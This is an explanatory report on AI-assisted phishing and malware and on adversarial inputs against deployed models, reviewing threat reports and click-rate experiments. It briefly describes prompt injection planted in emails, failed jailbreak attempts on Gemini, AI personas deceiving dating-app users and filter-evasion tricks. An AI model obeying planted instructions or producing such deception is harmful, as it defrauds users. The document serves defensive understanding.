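# AI-written phishing and malware, and adversarial inputs against deployed AI models

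## What are these two kinds of attack, and how do we know about them?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound on request. Its most familiar form is the language model, which powers chatbots and coding assistants. Criminals and government hacking groups use language models much as office workers do, to look things up and troubleshoot problems. They also use them as tools for attacks, to write deceptive messages (phishing) and harmful software (malware).

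AI can also be the attacker's target. Email providers, banks and software companies run models inside everyday products, and these are called deployed models. They take in material from strangers, such as incoming mail, uploaded files, photographs and web pages. An attacker can craft an adversarial input, which is material designed to make the model give a wrong answer or do what the attacker wants. It may be a slightly altered image or program, or a web page with hidden instructions for a chatbot.

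### Tool and target

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hacking groups, makes a similar distinction. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has one part headed "AI as a Tool" and another headed "AI as a Target". *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, has separate parts on attackers' use of AI and on the security of AI systems.

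Google's "target" is wider than adversarial inputs, though. In May the term mostly covered malicious add-ons for AI agents (programs in which a language model plans steps and uses tools) and tampered code libraries that companies build into their AI products. Attackers who get in this way don't have to deceive a model. By September it also covered spies and extortionists trying to steal companies' private models, prompts and research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. An adversarial input leaves the software unchanged and works only through what the model takes in. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws the same boundary, covering attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaving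 attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity.

The same attackers can carry out both kinds of attack. Google's November 2026 report, excerpted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, describes hackers who abuse generative tools to work at a larger scale and also exploit AI agents to get into companies.

### Phishing, malware and the software that looks for them

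Phishing is sending deceptive messages meant to make recipients open a link, run a file or give up a password. A common example is a text about a parcel held at customs, with a link to a copy of the postal service's payment page. Spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient. For example, an accounts clerk might get an email that names her manager and the supplier she paid last week. This takes more research than the parcel text, and until recently a person had to do that research.

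Malware is software written to harm or control a computer against its owner's interest. A free PDF converter that works as advertised is still malware if it also sends the browser's saved passwords to a stranger.

Security programs look for malware in two main ways. One is signature detection, which recognises malware by a fixed pattern in its file or code. Often the pattern is a hash, a short string of characters computed from the whole file. An antivirus program that deletes an email attachment on arrival may well have found the attachment's hash on a list of known bad files. The method is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, but changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. Polymorphic malware exploits this weakness by varying its code from copy to copy while keeping the same function.

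Behavioural detection recognises malware by what it does when it runs. If a document starts encrypting every photograph on the disk when opened, a security program can stop it, even if nobody has seen the document before. Mandiant advises security teams to rely less on lists of known hashes and more on spotting odd behaviour. This requires more judgement, because backup programs and disk-encryption tools also access many files quickly.

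Classifiers make many of these judgement calls. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class, such as "phishing" or "legitimate". In a spam filter, the classifier scores each message, say between 0 and 1, using features such as the sender's address, the wording and the links. The mail system then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a message that scores 0.93 goes to the spam folder and one that scores 0.88 goes to the inbox.

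Lowering a filter's threshold catches more phishing but also blocks more legitimate mail. In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 messages a day, 1,000 of them phishing. At a threshold of 0.9, the filter might catch 900 of the phishing messages and wrongly block 50 legitimate ones. At 0.7, it might catch 970 but block 990 legitimate messages, perhaps including a signed contract or a hospital appointment. Few companies would accept that trade, so the threshold stays high and some phishing gets through. An attacker whose message scores 0.93 needs only a small change to bring it below 0.9. Security work requires very low rates of both errors, and Vassilev and colleagues note that trying to achieve both makes models susceptible to adversarial attacks.

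How programs connect to language models matters for both kinds of attack. Most programs that use a language model send text over the internet to the model's provider and get text back, rather than containing the model themselves. They do this through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format for such requests. When a customer types a question into a travel site's help window, for example, the site may well forward it to a model provider and display the reply. Malware can send requests in the same way.

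People who run such products sometimes forget where the model is. Mandiant describes a client whose leaders worried that attackers would steal its model and corrupt its training data. The client's application called an outside provider's model through an API, so the client had no model or training data of its own to protect.

### Why the two kinds of attack meet

A phishing email usually has to get past a mail filter before anyone can read it, and malware usually has to get past a scanner before it can do much. Both may contain a classifier, so attackers have a reason to fool a classifier whether or not they used an AI model to write the email or malware. Security researchers use the term "evasion" for getting past a classifier with an adversarial input.

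The two kinds of attack have long been connected. Research on adversarial inputs is best known for work on images, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a model misidentify what is shown. Vassilev and colleagues trace early examples to 2004, about a decade before the influential work on image recognition, when researchers showed that crafted messages could defeat the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. They also describe prominent cases of evasion outside pure research settings, involving face recognition, phishing web page detection and malware classification. In the last two, adversarial inputs help phishing or malware get past a defence. The attackers in the phishing case used only simple techniques, such as cropping and blurring images.

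Attackers who write phishing emails or malware face limits that attackers who alter pictures do not. Someone who wants to mislead an image classifier can change every pixel slightly and still have a picture, but a program with randomly altered bytes will probably crash. A phishing email has to get past a filter and also persuade a person, and changes that help with one may hurt the other. For example, an email stripped of every suspicious word may pass the filter but persuade nobody.

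A language model can help with this balancing act, since rewording a message while keeping its meaning is one of its strengths. An email written by one model could also attack another. If the defender uses a language model to sort or summarise mail, the sender can try prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the email for that model to follow.

### What investigations, records and experiments can show

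Public knowledge of these attacks comes from incident investigations, model providers' account records, field experiments and laboratory tests. Each source is suited to different questions, and much confusion comes from using one to answer a question that requires another.

**Incident investigations** begin when an organisation finds an intruder and calls in specialists, who go through logs, disks and any files the attacker left behind. They provide the best evidence of real harm, because there is a victim and usually a reconstruction of what the attacker took and how. They are poor evidence of how common attacks are, because each firm sees only victims who noticed the intrusion, could afford an investigator and chose that firm. The cases therefore leave out thefts that nobody notices and probably most small businesses that pay a fake invoice.

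Investigators have the finished message or program but seldom the AI conversation that produced it, so they may have to infer the model's part from style. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attack code that exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and stated with high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. It based this conclusion on the code's tutorial-like explanations, neat textbook formatting and a severity rating that the model had apparently made up. The invented rating is fairly strong evidence, but the formatting is much weaker evidence because many human programmers also write neat code. An attacker who deletes the explanations before using the code removes much of this evidence, so counting such traces could miss a lot of AI-written malware.

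**A provider's account records** give the most direct view of how attackers use a model, because they show what an account requested and what the model returned, including failed attempts. Drawing on Google's records, Mandiant reported that attackers in early 2025 tried publicly available tricks to make Gemini, Google's language model, write ransomware, and that the tricks failed. An investigation of a victim's computers would not have revealed those attempts.

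But the records cover only the provider's own users. Mandiant also reports that Iranian groups accounted for 75% of the use of Gemini for influence operations, meaning covert propaganda campaigns. That figure is a share of the activity Google identified on Gemini, so it leaves out propagandists who used another company's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine. Even on Gemini, Google must first recognise an account as hostile, and attackers try to prevent this. One group linked to China posed as contestants in a hacking competition. Others send their requests through relay services that pool many accounts, which can make it hard to tell who made which request.

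The provider also can't see what an attacker does with the model's reply, and this often remains unknown. Its records are therefore good evidence of what attackers want but weaker evidence of what they achieve. Google saw influence operators ask for help with articles and other material, but Google Threat Intelligence Group had not found that material in circulation. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes another case, in which spies linked to China used Gemini to design an automated break-in system. The activity Google saw went no further than attempts to build it.

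**Field experiments** directly measure how well phishing messages work. Researchers send harmless imitation phishing to people at a company or university, randomly assign different messages to different groups, and compare the click rates (the share of delivered messages whose link the recipient opened). Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the messages. Only this kind of evidence can settle whether AI-written phishing persuades more people than human-written phishing.

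A phishing experiment needs many participants to show whether AI-written messages work better than human-written ones. Suppose 200 employees get a human-written message and 20 of them click, while another 200 get an AI-written message and 30 click. The click rates are 10% and 15%, but the 95% margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 6.5 points either way, so the result is consistent with either a large advantage for the AI or no advantage. Even a large experiment describes one population, with its own training and habits, at one moment, and a message that fools students may not fool bank staff. The organisers also usually arrange for the mail filter to let their messages through, in which case the experiment measures how persuasive the messages are but not how likely they are to be delivered. A click also doesn't mean that a password was stolen. Malware has no real equivalent to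 these experiments, because infecting strangers to measure the effect would be unethical.

**Laboratory tests** show what is possible. A researcher tries to defeat a model or a detection product under conditions the researcher sets, which often favor the attacker. In a white-box attack, the researcher knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, which an outsider rarely does. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the main purpose is to learn how a system holds up against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the researcher can only send inputs and see the outputs, which is closer to an outsider's position.

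Success in such a test proves that a weakness exists, but not that criminals use it. Vassilev and colleagues list several commercial security products that researchers managed to fool, and say these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. Companies also commission tests of their own AI products, a practice security firms call red teaming. These tests are more realistic because they target real products, but they show only that hired experts got in, not whether anyone else has tried.

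### Who publishes the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Google is an unusually clear example. It makes Gemini, investigates break-ins through Mandiant and sells security products, and SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) therefore places it on both sides of the fight. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the company's November threat report, says that attackers now turn software updates into attacks with no human involvement, then offers Google's own defence product in the next paragraph. Mandiant also urges regular red teaming, a service it sells.

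None of this makes the findings false. Google has records that no university could get, and outsiders have no good substitute for them. The commercial interest more likely affects which cases a company publishes and how prominently it announces them, so its less publicized statements deserve attention. In September, Google's researchers had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security. In November, they described a system that worked without human involvement, but their chief analyst also told Hindustan Times that most attackers were still targeting known, unfixed flaws, only faster and at greater scale. The product announcement does not include that remark.

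Press coverage can make the evidence seem more extensive than it is. SecurityWeek, Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine and Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* all covered Google's September report, so a reader of all four articles would still have only Google's evidence. Some of the broadest statements in such coverage are assumptions rather than measurements. "We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity," Google's chief analyst said in Infosecurity Magazine. He may well be right, but nobody has a list of all threat actors to check that assumption against.

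## How do attackers use generative AI for phishing?

To phish a company, attackers have to choose targets, invent a believable sender, write the message, build a fake login page, answer the people who reply, and get everything past the mail filter. They have used AI for all of these tasks, usually to do work that people already did by hand, but faster or in more languages. Microsoft, in *AI as tradecraft* (2026), calls AI a "force multiplier" for this reason, and notes that people still choose the targets and decide when to attack. The closest thing to a new ability is conversation, because a model can keep up thousands of exchanges that would otherwise need hundreds of staff.

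### Choosing and researching targets

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were asking AI models for organisation charts of large companies, especially their finance, internal security and human resources departments, and for the names of outside firms those companies dealt with. An attacker with this information knows who pays invoices, who that person's manager is and which supplier's name would look normal in their inbox. One attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of an important target's computer, and asked the AI for photographs of the target using it.

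The clearest link between this kind of research and a real attack involves UNC6418, Google's label for a group that used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The link is weaker for Temp.HEX, a group based in China. It compiled detailed information on particular people, some of them in Pakistan, and soon included similar targets there in a campaign, but Google did not see it target anyone as a direct result of the research.

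Generative AI speeds up the research that attackers do on their targets. Spies kept files on defence officials long before language models existed, and anyone patient enough can piece together an organisation chart from job sites and press releases. But when this research takes so little time and effort, an attacker can profile a payroll assistant as carefully as a chief executive.

### Inventing a sender

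APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to engage. APT42 also researched the target's possible business partners to find a credible reason for getting in touch, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. UNC2970, a North Korean group that often poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up technical job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies, as a real recruiter might.

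Other North Koreans pose as job applicants. Microsoft tracks some of them as Jasper Sleet, a group that places workers in remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false names. The group has used AI to generate lists of names that suit a claimed nationality and to pick out the skills listed in job advertisements. It used a face-swapping app to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide accents in interviews. The aim is to get hired and then misuse the access that comes with the job, so this isn't quite phishing, though it requires the same skill at making up a person.

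The suspected North Korean cluster MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE used fake recruiters to attack cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes how the recruiters steered targets to bogus meeting sites. There, the targets met a "ClickFix" lure, a fake technical problem whose supposed solution is to run a command. The command was presented as a diagnostic script, but it let the attackers in. (Once inside, they also tampered with the companies' AI coding assistant.)

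The recruiters' photos carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image tools add to their output. This is unusually good evidence that AI made the photos, much better than a face that merely looks artificial. The watermark doesn't show who wrote the recruiters' messages, though, and a photo without one could still come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

Fake recruiters and fake photos predate generative AI, but a generated face removes one check. A reverse image search may find the original of a stolen photo, whereas a newly generated face has no original. Attackers can lose this advantage by reusing a face. Microsoft found Jasper Sleet using the same AI-generated photo, with slight variations, for several supposedly different applicants.

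### Writing and translating

Clumsy grammar and odd phrasing, which staff have long learned to look for in suspicious emails, are now much less useful as signs of phishing. Microsoft has seen attackers use AI to write spear phishing emails in several languages with native fluency, and to tailor them to details such as the recipient's job title and recent activity. APT42 used Gemini to translate to and from other languages and to explain unfamiliar phrases and references, so the model could help it understand replies as well as write messages.

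OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for using AI to support phishing and scripting. Their activity overlapped with that of groups that security firms had already tied to attacks, and it fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which links the sender to AI use directly rather than through the style of the emails.

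Generative AI lets a gang attempt phishing in countries whose languages none of its members speak. Attackers could always hire a translator, but the translator cost money, took time and might inform on them. Experiments can test whether fluent messages also get more clicks.

### Building the fake page

Many criminals rent their fake pages from phishing-as-a-service platforms, which also provide the software for collecting what victims type. Customers supply the targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) examined a dozen Chinese-language services of this kind.

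One of them, Darcula, has replaced its fixed templates with AI-powered page generators and browser automation. A customer enters the address of a real website, and the platform copies its code and appearance. Help Net Security's *Chinese phishing gangs grow into a force to be reckoned with* (2026) quotes Google's point that each page is now unique, which weakens signature detection just as polymorphic malware does. Attackers could already copy websites without AI, so the variety is the more important change.

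Jieyou, another Chinese-language platform, has a built-in chatbot. Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits* lists Jieyou among the tools in Google's November report and says the chatbot helps build phishing panels, a term that usually means the control screens from which a criminal runs fake pages. The chatbot gives technical support to criminals rather than talking to victims, and its main effect is probably that customers need less skill.

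Google made similar allegations in a 2026 lawsuit against a network it calls the Outsider Enterprise, which it accuses of using AI tools, including Gemini, to build convincing copies of government and company websites. The complaint mentions more than 8,000 fake sites and about 2.5 million scam texts to Android users, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Takes Legal Action Against Chinese Hackers Accused Of Weaponising Gemini AI*. HotHardware's *FBI And Google Crush AI Scam Ring Behind 1.59 Million Phishing URLs* puts the number of sites at around 9,000. These figures cover the whole operation, and neither article gives the share of pages built with AI.

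Some changes credited to AI have little to do with it. The Chinese-language phishing services now let a criminal watch a victim's session live and capture a one-time passcode as the victim types it, which defeats many two-step logins. This requires a good control panel and an attentive operator. Fixed templates also still sell. Help Net Security reports that a platform called YY Lai Yu has offered more than 400 of them for Japanese brands and services alone since late 2025.

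### Keeping up a conversation

Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the term "rapport-building phishing" for operations in which a model keeps up a believable conversation over several messages. The attacker sends the malicious link or file only after the target trusts the sender. This also helps the attacker evade email filters, because a friendly first message with no link or attachment contains little for a filter to score.

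The best numbers on automated conversation come from a deceptive dating-app operation that Anthropic found in April 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese studio was running more than 20 dating apps with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model, and *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the details. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. When a user asked for a video call or wanted to move to another platform, a human employee could step in. The studio made money by selling virtual coins for matches and messages rather than by phishing, but a phisher could divide the work between AI and humans in the same way.

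Those 2.36 million messages come to almost 170,000 a day. Matching that by hand would take about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours a day. Criminal gangs have run chat operations with large staffs before, so the task is not new. But reducing the labor this much makes it practical to spend weeks chatting with people who would never have been worth an employee's time.

A skilled attacker may not need a model for the conversation. UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea, took over a cryptocurrency executive's Telegram account and used it to build rapport with someone at a financial technology company. It then sent an invitation to what looked like a Zoom meeting. CoinGeek's *Google: North Korean hackers use AI-deepfakes to target crypto* reports that the victim described a fake video of another company's chief executive on the call. Mandiant investigated but found no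 forensic evidence confirming the use of AI. Even if the video was a deepfake, much of the victim's trust came from the stolen account.

### Hiding the payload from filters

Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes a phishing campaign the company blocked in August 2025, in which the attackers had probably used AI to disguise their code. The emails came from a small business's hijacked account and looked like file-sharing notices. The attachment was named to look like a PDF but was an SVG, an image format that can also contain a program. When the recipient opened it, the browser went to a page with a "prove you are human" test. Microsoft did not see what came after that page but expected a fake login form.

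Attackers usually scramble such a program so that a scanner can't read it, but this one looked like a sales dashboard to anyone who glanced at the file. The file contained a chart that was invisible on screen and a long string of words such as "revenue" and "shares". The words encoded instructions for the browser, which a script in the file decoded.

The evidence for AI authorship is weaker than the evidence for the attack. Microsoft's analysts suspected a language model because the disguise was so unusual, so they asked Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Its output rated the code as very likely AI-written, based on long descriptive names with random endings, an overbuilt structure, stiff generic comments, formulaic disguise techniques and some unnecessary formatting. These clues are reasonable, but programs that scramble code automatically can also add random endings. Microsoft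 doesn't report how often Copilot gets such questions wrong, so AI authorship is likely but unproven.

Attackers have long hidden code, but Microsoft had not seen this disguise before. It failed because the filter detected other signs, including an email addressed to its own sender with the real recipients hidden, an odd file type and a web domain already linked to phishing. None of these depended on who or what had written the code. The campaign was small, so its failure is weak evidence of how a better-planned one would do.

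Attackers also evade filters without using AI. The Chinese-language services send messages through iMessage and RCS, the successor to SMS. Both can encrypt messages, which keeps phone companies from filtering them by content. YY Lai Yu makes visitors click a button before they see its fake pages, which stops many of security companies' automated scanners.

### Running the stages together

As of March 2026, Microsoft had seen attackers experiment with AI agents but not use them at scale. One North Korean group, Coral Sleet, was already using agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test its malware.

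By September, Anthropic had a case in which attackers used AI for more of the phishing process. A Russian state-linked espionage group, which the company calls GTG-20006, built AI workflows that researched and registered web domains, set up the hosting, sent the phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying* reports that Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. That number includes organisations the group had only researched or planned to attack.

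Ordinary scripts have sent bulk phishing for decades, and each step in this chain is familiar. A model can now also handle the set-up work between the steps, which used to need a technician. In several operations in Anthropic's report, people still mostly chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

### How much malicious email is AI-written?

The best measurement of how often attackers use AI comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the email security company Barracuda in 2025. They studied unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They estimated that by the end of that period, AI was writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, in which the sender poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment.

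Neither figure measures the AI-written share of phishing, because much spam is just unwanted advertising and business email compromise often contains no link or file. The gap between them may still reflect how much text each kind of attacker needs. A spammer needs a large amount of passable text, which a language model can produce at almost no cost. Someone posing as a finance director may need only three short sentences, which are easy to write without help.

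The researchers trained detectors to recognise AI-written text. To see how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing, they tested them on emails from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, assuming that people had written nearly all of those emails. The test is sensible, but it can't show how many AI-written emails the detectors miss, because nobody has a large collection of criminals' emails labelled to show whether a person or an AI wrote each one.

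Missed emails can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written emails and correctly flags 80% of AI-written ones. If *s* is the true AI-written share, the detector will flag 0.80*s* + 0.02(1 − *s*) of all emails. If it flags 30%, then *s* is about 36%. But if it really catches only 60% of AI-written emails, the same 30% means that *s* is about 48%. (These numbers are invented, and are not the error rates of the detectors in the study.)

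The false alarm rate can also change over time. Spam in 2025 advertised different things from spam in 2022, so a detector that rarely misjudged the older emails may misjudge more of the newer ones. It is also unclear whether an email that a person wrote and a model then corrected should count as AI-written.

Attackers can deliberately make AI-written text harder to detect. In August 2026, Google investigated a platform for automated propaganda campaigns whose operators told the models to include typos, according to Help Net Security. If phishers did the same, detectors would probably miss more AI-written emails, and the estimated share of AI-written emails would be too low.

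## Does AI-written phishing fool more people?

Experiments so far have not clearly shown that people click on a phishing email more often because an AI wrote it. They show that people click more often on personalised emails, and AI makes personalisation very cheap. In the best experiment, a skilled person's emails got more than twice the click rate of the AI's, though the AI models were small. The popular claim that AI phishing works 4.5 times as well comes from a much smaller experiment, in which human experts did as well as the AI.

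### Personalised phishing at a German university

For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig. Each person got one kind of email, which was either personalised or generic and written by either an AI or a person.

To personalise the AI emails, software searched the web for each recipient's email address and downloaded the top five results. Language models then picked out the details about that person, condensed them into a profile, chose a plausible fake sender, such as someone from a conference or training programme, and wrote the email. The researchers used small models that they could run on their own hardware because they assumed an attacker would not want to leave records with an AI company.

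A senior researcher with phishing experience wrote the personalised human emails for 100 randomly chosen people. The researcher had five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write each email, and used the same fake senders as the AI.

The generic emails were the same for everyone. The human-written one, adapted from the university's earlier phishing training, told staff to change their password for a file-sharing service. The one written by OpenAI's GPT-4o invited them to take a survey about internal communications.

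| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, AI-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The two generic emails did about equally well. They differed by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. But this compares only one AI-written email with one human-written email, and staff may have recognised the human-written one because it resembled earlier training messages.

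Among the personalised emails, the human-written ones had a much higher click rate than the AI-written ones. Only 99 of the human-written emails were delivered, so their true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10.4%. One person wrote all the human-written emails, so a less skilled phisher might not have beaten the AI.

### Does personalisation almost triple the click rate?

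Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, giving a factor of 2.74. Both figures also appear in the final version, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Their detailed results, however, support a smaller effect.

Part of the problem is how the figures were calculated. The published click rate for personalised AI emails, 10.0%, is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent. The other three rates use emails delivered, and on that basis the AI's rate is 10.4%. The factor of 2.74 seems to include the human-written spear phishing, because the click rate was 10.8% for all personalised emails and 3.9% for all generic ones, a ratio of 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, the news page from the research institute BIFOLD, gives "three times" near the top and 2.4 times further down. Dividing 10.0% by the 4.1% for the human-written generic email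 would give 2.4.

A more serious problem is that the groups contained different kinds of people. Only staff with some public information online could get a personalised email, but about 85% of the people who received a generic email had none. People with no online presence may use email less, and some of their accounts may be inactive. They clicked on only 3.6% of the generic emails they received.

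The researchers anticipated this problem and also sent generic emails to 600 randomly selected people who did have public information. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 (5.9%) got a click. That is the fair comparison for the AI's 10.4%, which is about 1.8 times as high (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 2.5). Personalisation therefore probably came close to doubling the click rate, and is unlikely to have tripled it.

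Half of those generic emails were written by humans, so even this comparison mixes two questions. Against the AI-written generic email alone, the ratio is about 1.5, and the confidence interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

The effect also depended on how much the AI knew. Czybik and colleagues divided people with public information into three groups of similar size, by the length of the profile the AI had written about them. This table combines the two generic emails:

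| Length of profile | Personalised AI email | Generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Personalisation had the least effect on people about whom the AI had the most information. The researchers suggest that models given a lot of material paraphrased more and lost the concrete details that make an email convincing. Their measurements support this only weakly. For example, the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one.

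Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are warier. But they clicked on generic emails just as often as people with short profiles did, which counts against this explanation, though ten clicks in each group is very weak evidence. Perhaps well-known academics get so many real conference invitations that they have little interest in another.

A survey suggests another way extra detail can backfire. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults in the US to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for them. The least personalised emails mentioned only the person's workplace. The second level added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker and a shared project.

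The odds that people said they would open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the first level to the last. But details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to the channel made people suspicious. The participants knew they were looking at phishing, so their answers are better evidence of what makes an email believable than of how often people would click.

### How far the German result applies

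A week before the first phishing email, the university told staff to expect a phishing exercise and asked them to delete anything suspicious. This probably reduced clicking, so Czybik and colleagues treat their 10% click rate as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. That is reasonable, but the measured benefit of personalisation may not be a lower bound. If the warning mainly helped people spot generic emails, personalisation would make less difference to people who hadn't been warned.

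The university also exempted the sender from its spam filter, as is usual in such experiments. The exemption may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. Real attackers might still have more trouble getting past a filter, for instance if they reuse a blocklisted web domain.

All the fake senders had some academic connection. A conference invitation is a natural email for a university employee to receive, but phishing emails to a hospital or a building firm would need different pretexts. The experiment also could not measure how many people would have given up a password, because anyone who clicked saw a page about phishing rather than a fake login form.

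### Clicks are not stolen passwords

A fake login page can greatly change the result. In *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing*, Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues (2024) worked with the security team of a large US public university, which regularly sends simulated phishing emails to about 9,000 employees. The team recorded who clicked and who then entered data, without storing what they typed. People wrote the October 2023 emails, and GPT-4 wrote the November ones.

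In both months, some of the emails appeared to come from the recipient's own supervisor. A larger share of recipients clicked in the human-written version (37.5%) than in the AI-written version (22.8%), but a smaller share entered data (7.7% versus 10.0%). Among people who clicked, 21% entered data after the human-written email and 44% after the AI-written one.

This doesn't show that GPT-4 is better at stealing passwords. The October email asked for pictures for a presentation, while the November emails asked employees to enter ideas for a holiday party in a shared spreadsheet. A login page may seem more normal in front of a spreadsheet. Some employees had also received extra training before the November emails because they had entered data in October.

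The other emails show how much the topic matters. About 15% of recipients clicked on an urgent human-written request from human resources, and 4% clicked on an AI-written announcement of new dining options. Only 6 of the 2,925 people who received the dining email entered any data. Among the university's human-written campaigns that year, monthly click rates ranged from 2.3% to 26.6%. When an experiment compares one AI-written email with one human-written email on a different topic, much of the difference in results may come from the topic.

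Galiopoulos and colleagues report one comparison that holds both the topic and the author constant. GPT-4 wrote two versions of the party email, one that greeted recipients by first name and one that began "Hi Team". Of those who received the first-name version, 20.1% clicked, compared with 25.6% for the team version. A party invitation is usually for everyone, so the less personal greeting may have been more believable.

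Commercial data also shows that clicks and submitted credentials can change at different rates. Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026) covers a report by Pistachio, which runs simulated phishing for 648 organisations. Between the six-month and twelve-month stages of its programmes, clicks fell by 27% and submitted credentials by 41%, so anyone tracking only clicks would have underestimated the improvement. However, the two stages did not include exactly the same people.

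### Where the claim of "4.5 times" comes from

In its annual security report for 2025, Microsoft put the click rate of AI-automated phishing at 54%, against 12% for ordinary phishing. This report is the usual source for the claim that AI makes phishing 4.5 times as effective. Both percentages match those in Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, so the claim almost certainly rests on that experiment. Heiding and colleagues wrote that the AI emails did "350% better" than the control group, which means 4.5 times as well.

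They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who signed up to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails. Each participant stated their affiliation and field, which helped the AI tool find the right person online. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the later journal version, report precise rates from which one can work out the number of clicks:

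| Email | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The AI emails were probably more effective than the control email, but the groups were far too small to support a figure as precise as "4.5 times". The data are consistent with anything from about 1.5 to 14 times as effective.

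A bigger problem is that the ratio of 4.5 compares highly targeted phishing with nearly generic phishing, so AI is not the only difference. The AI emails drew on each person's research interests and colleagues. The control email was ordinary spam that the researchers had toned down until email programs accepted it. The experts wrote one email about a research project for their whole group, and it also did 4.5 times as well as the control.

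The experiment also can't show that AI matched the experts. The two click rates were almost identical, but the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points either way.

A technical mistake also affected the experts' result. The link displayed wrongly in 11 of their 24 emails, and about 72% of the people who got those emails clicked. That works out to 8 clicks, which leaves 5 among the 13 people whose emails displayed properly, or 38%. The faulty link may have looked more authentic, or the difference may be due to chance.

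The German experiment gives a better estimate of what an attacker might gain from personalisation. Its figure of about 1.8 falls within the broad range from Heiding's experiment, so the two results are consistent. Heiding and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had more information about their targets, so the true effect may have been larger in their experiment.

### Are newer models more persuasive?

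In early tests, phishing emails written by people mostly fooled more recipients than AI-written ones. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024) tested 112 people in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*. According to Czybik and colleagues, GPT-4's emails got click rates of up to 44%, while emails people wrote using psychological techniques got up to 79%.

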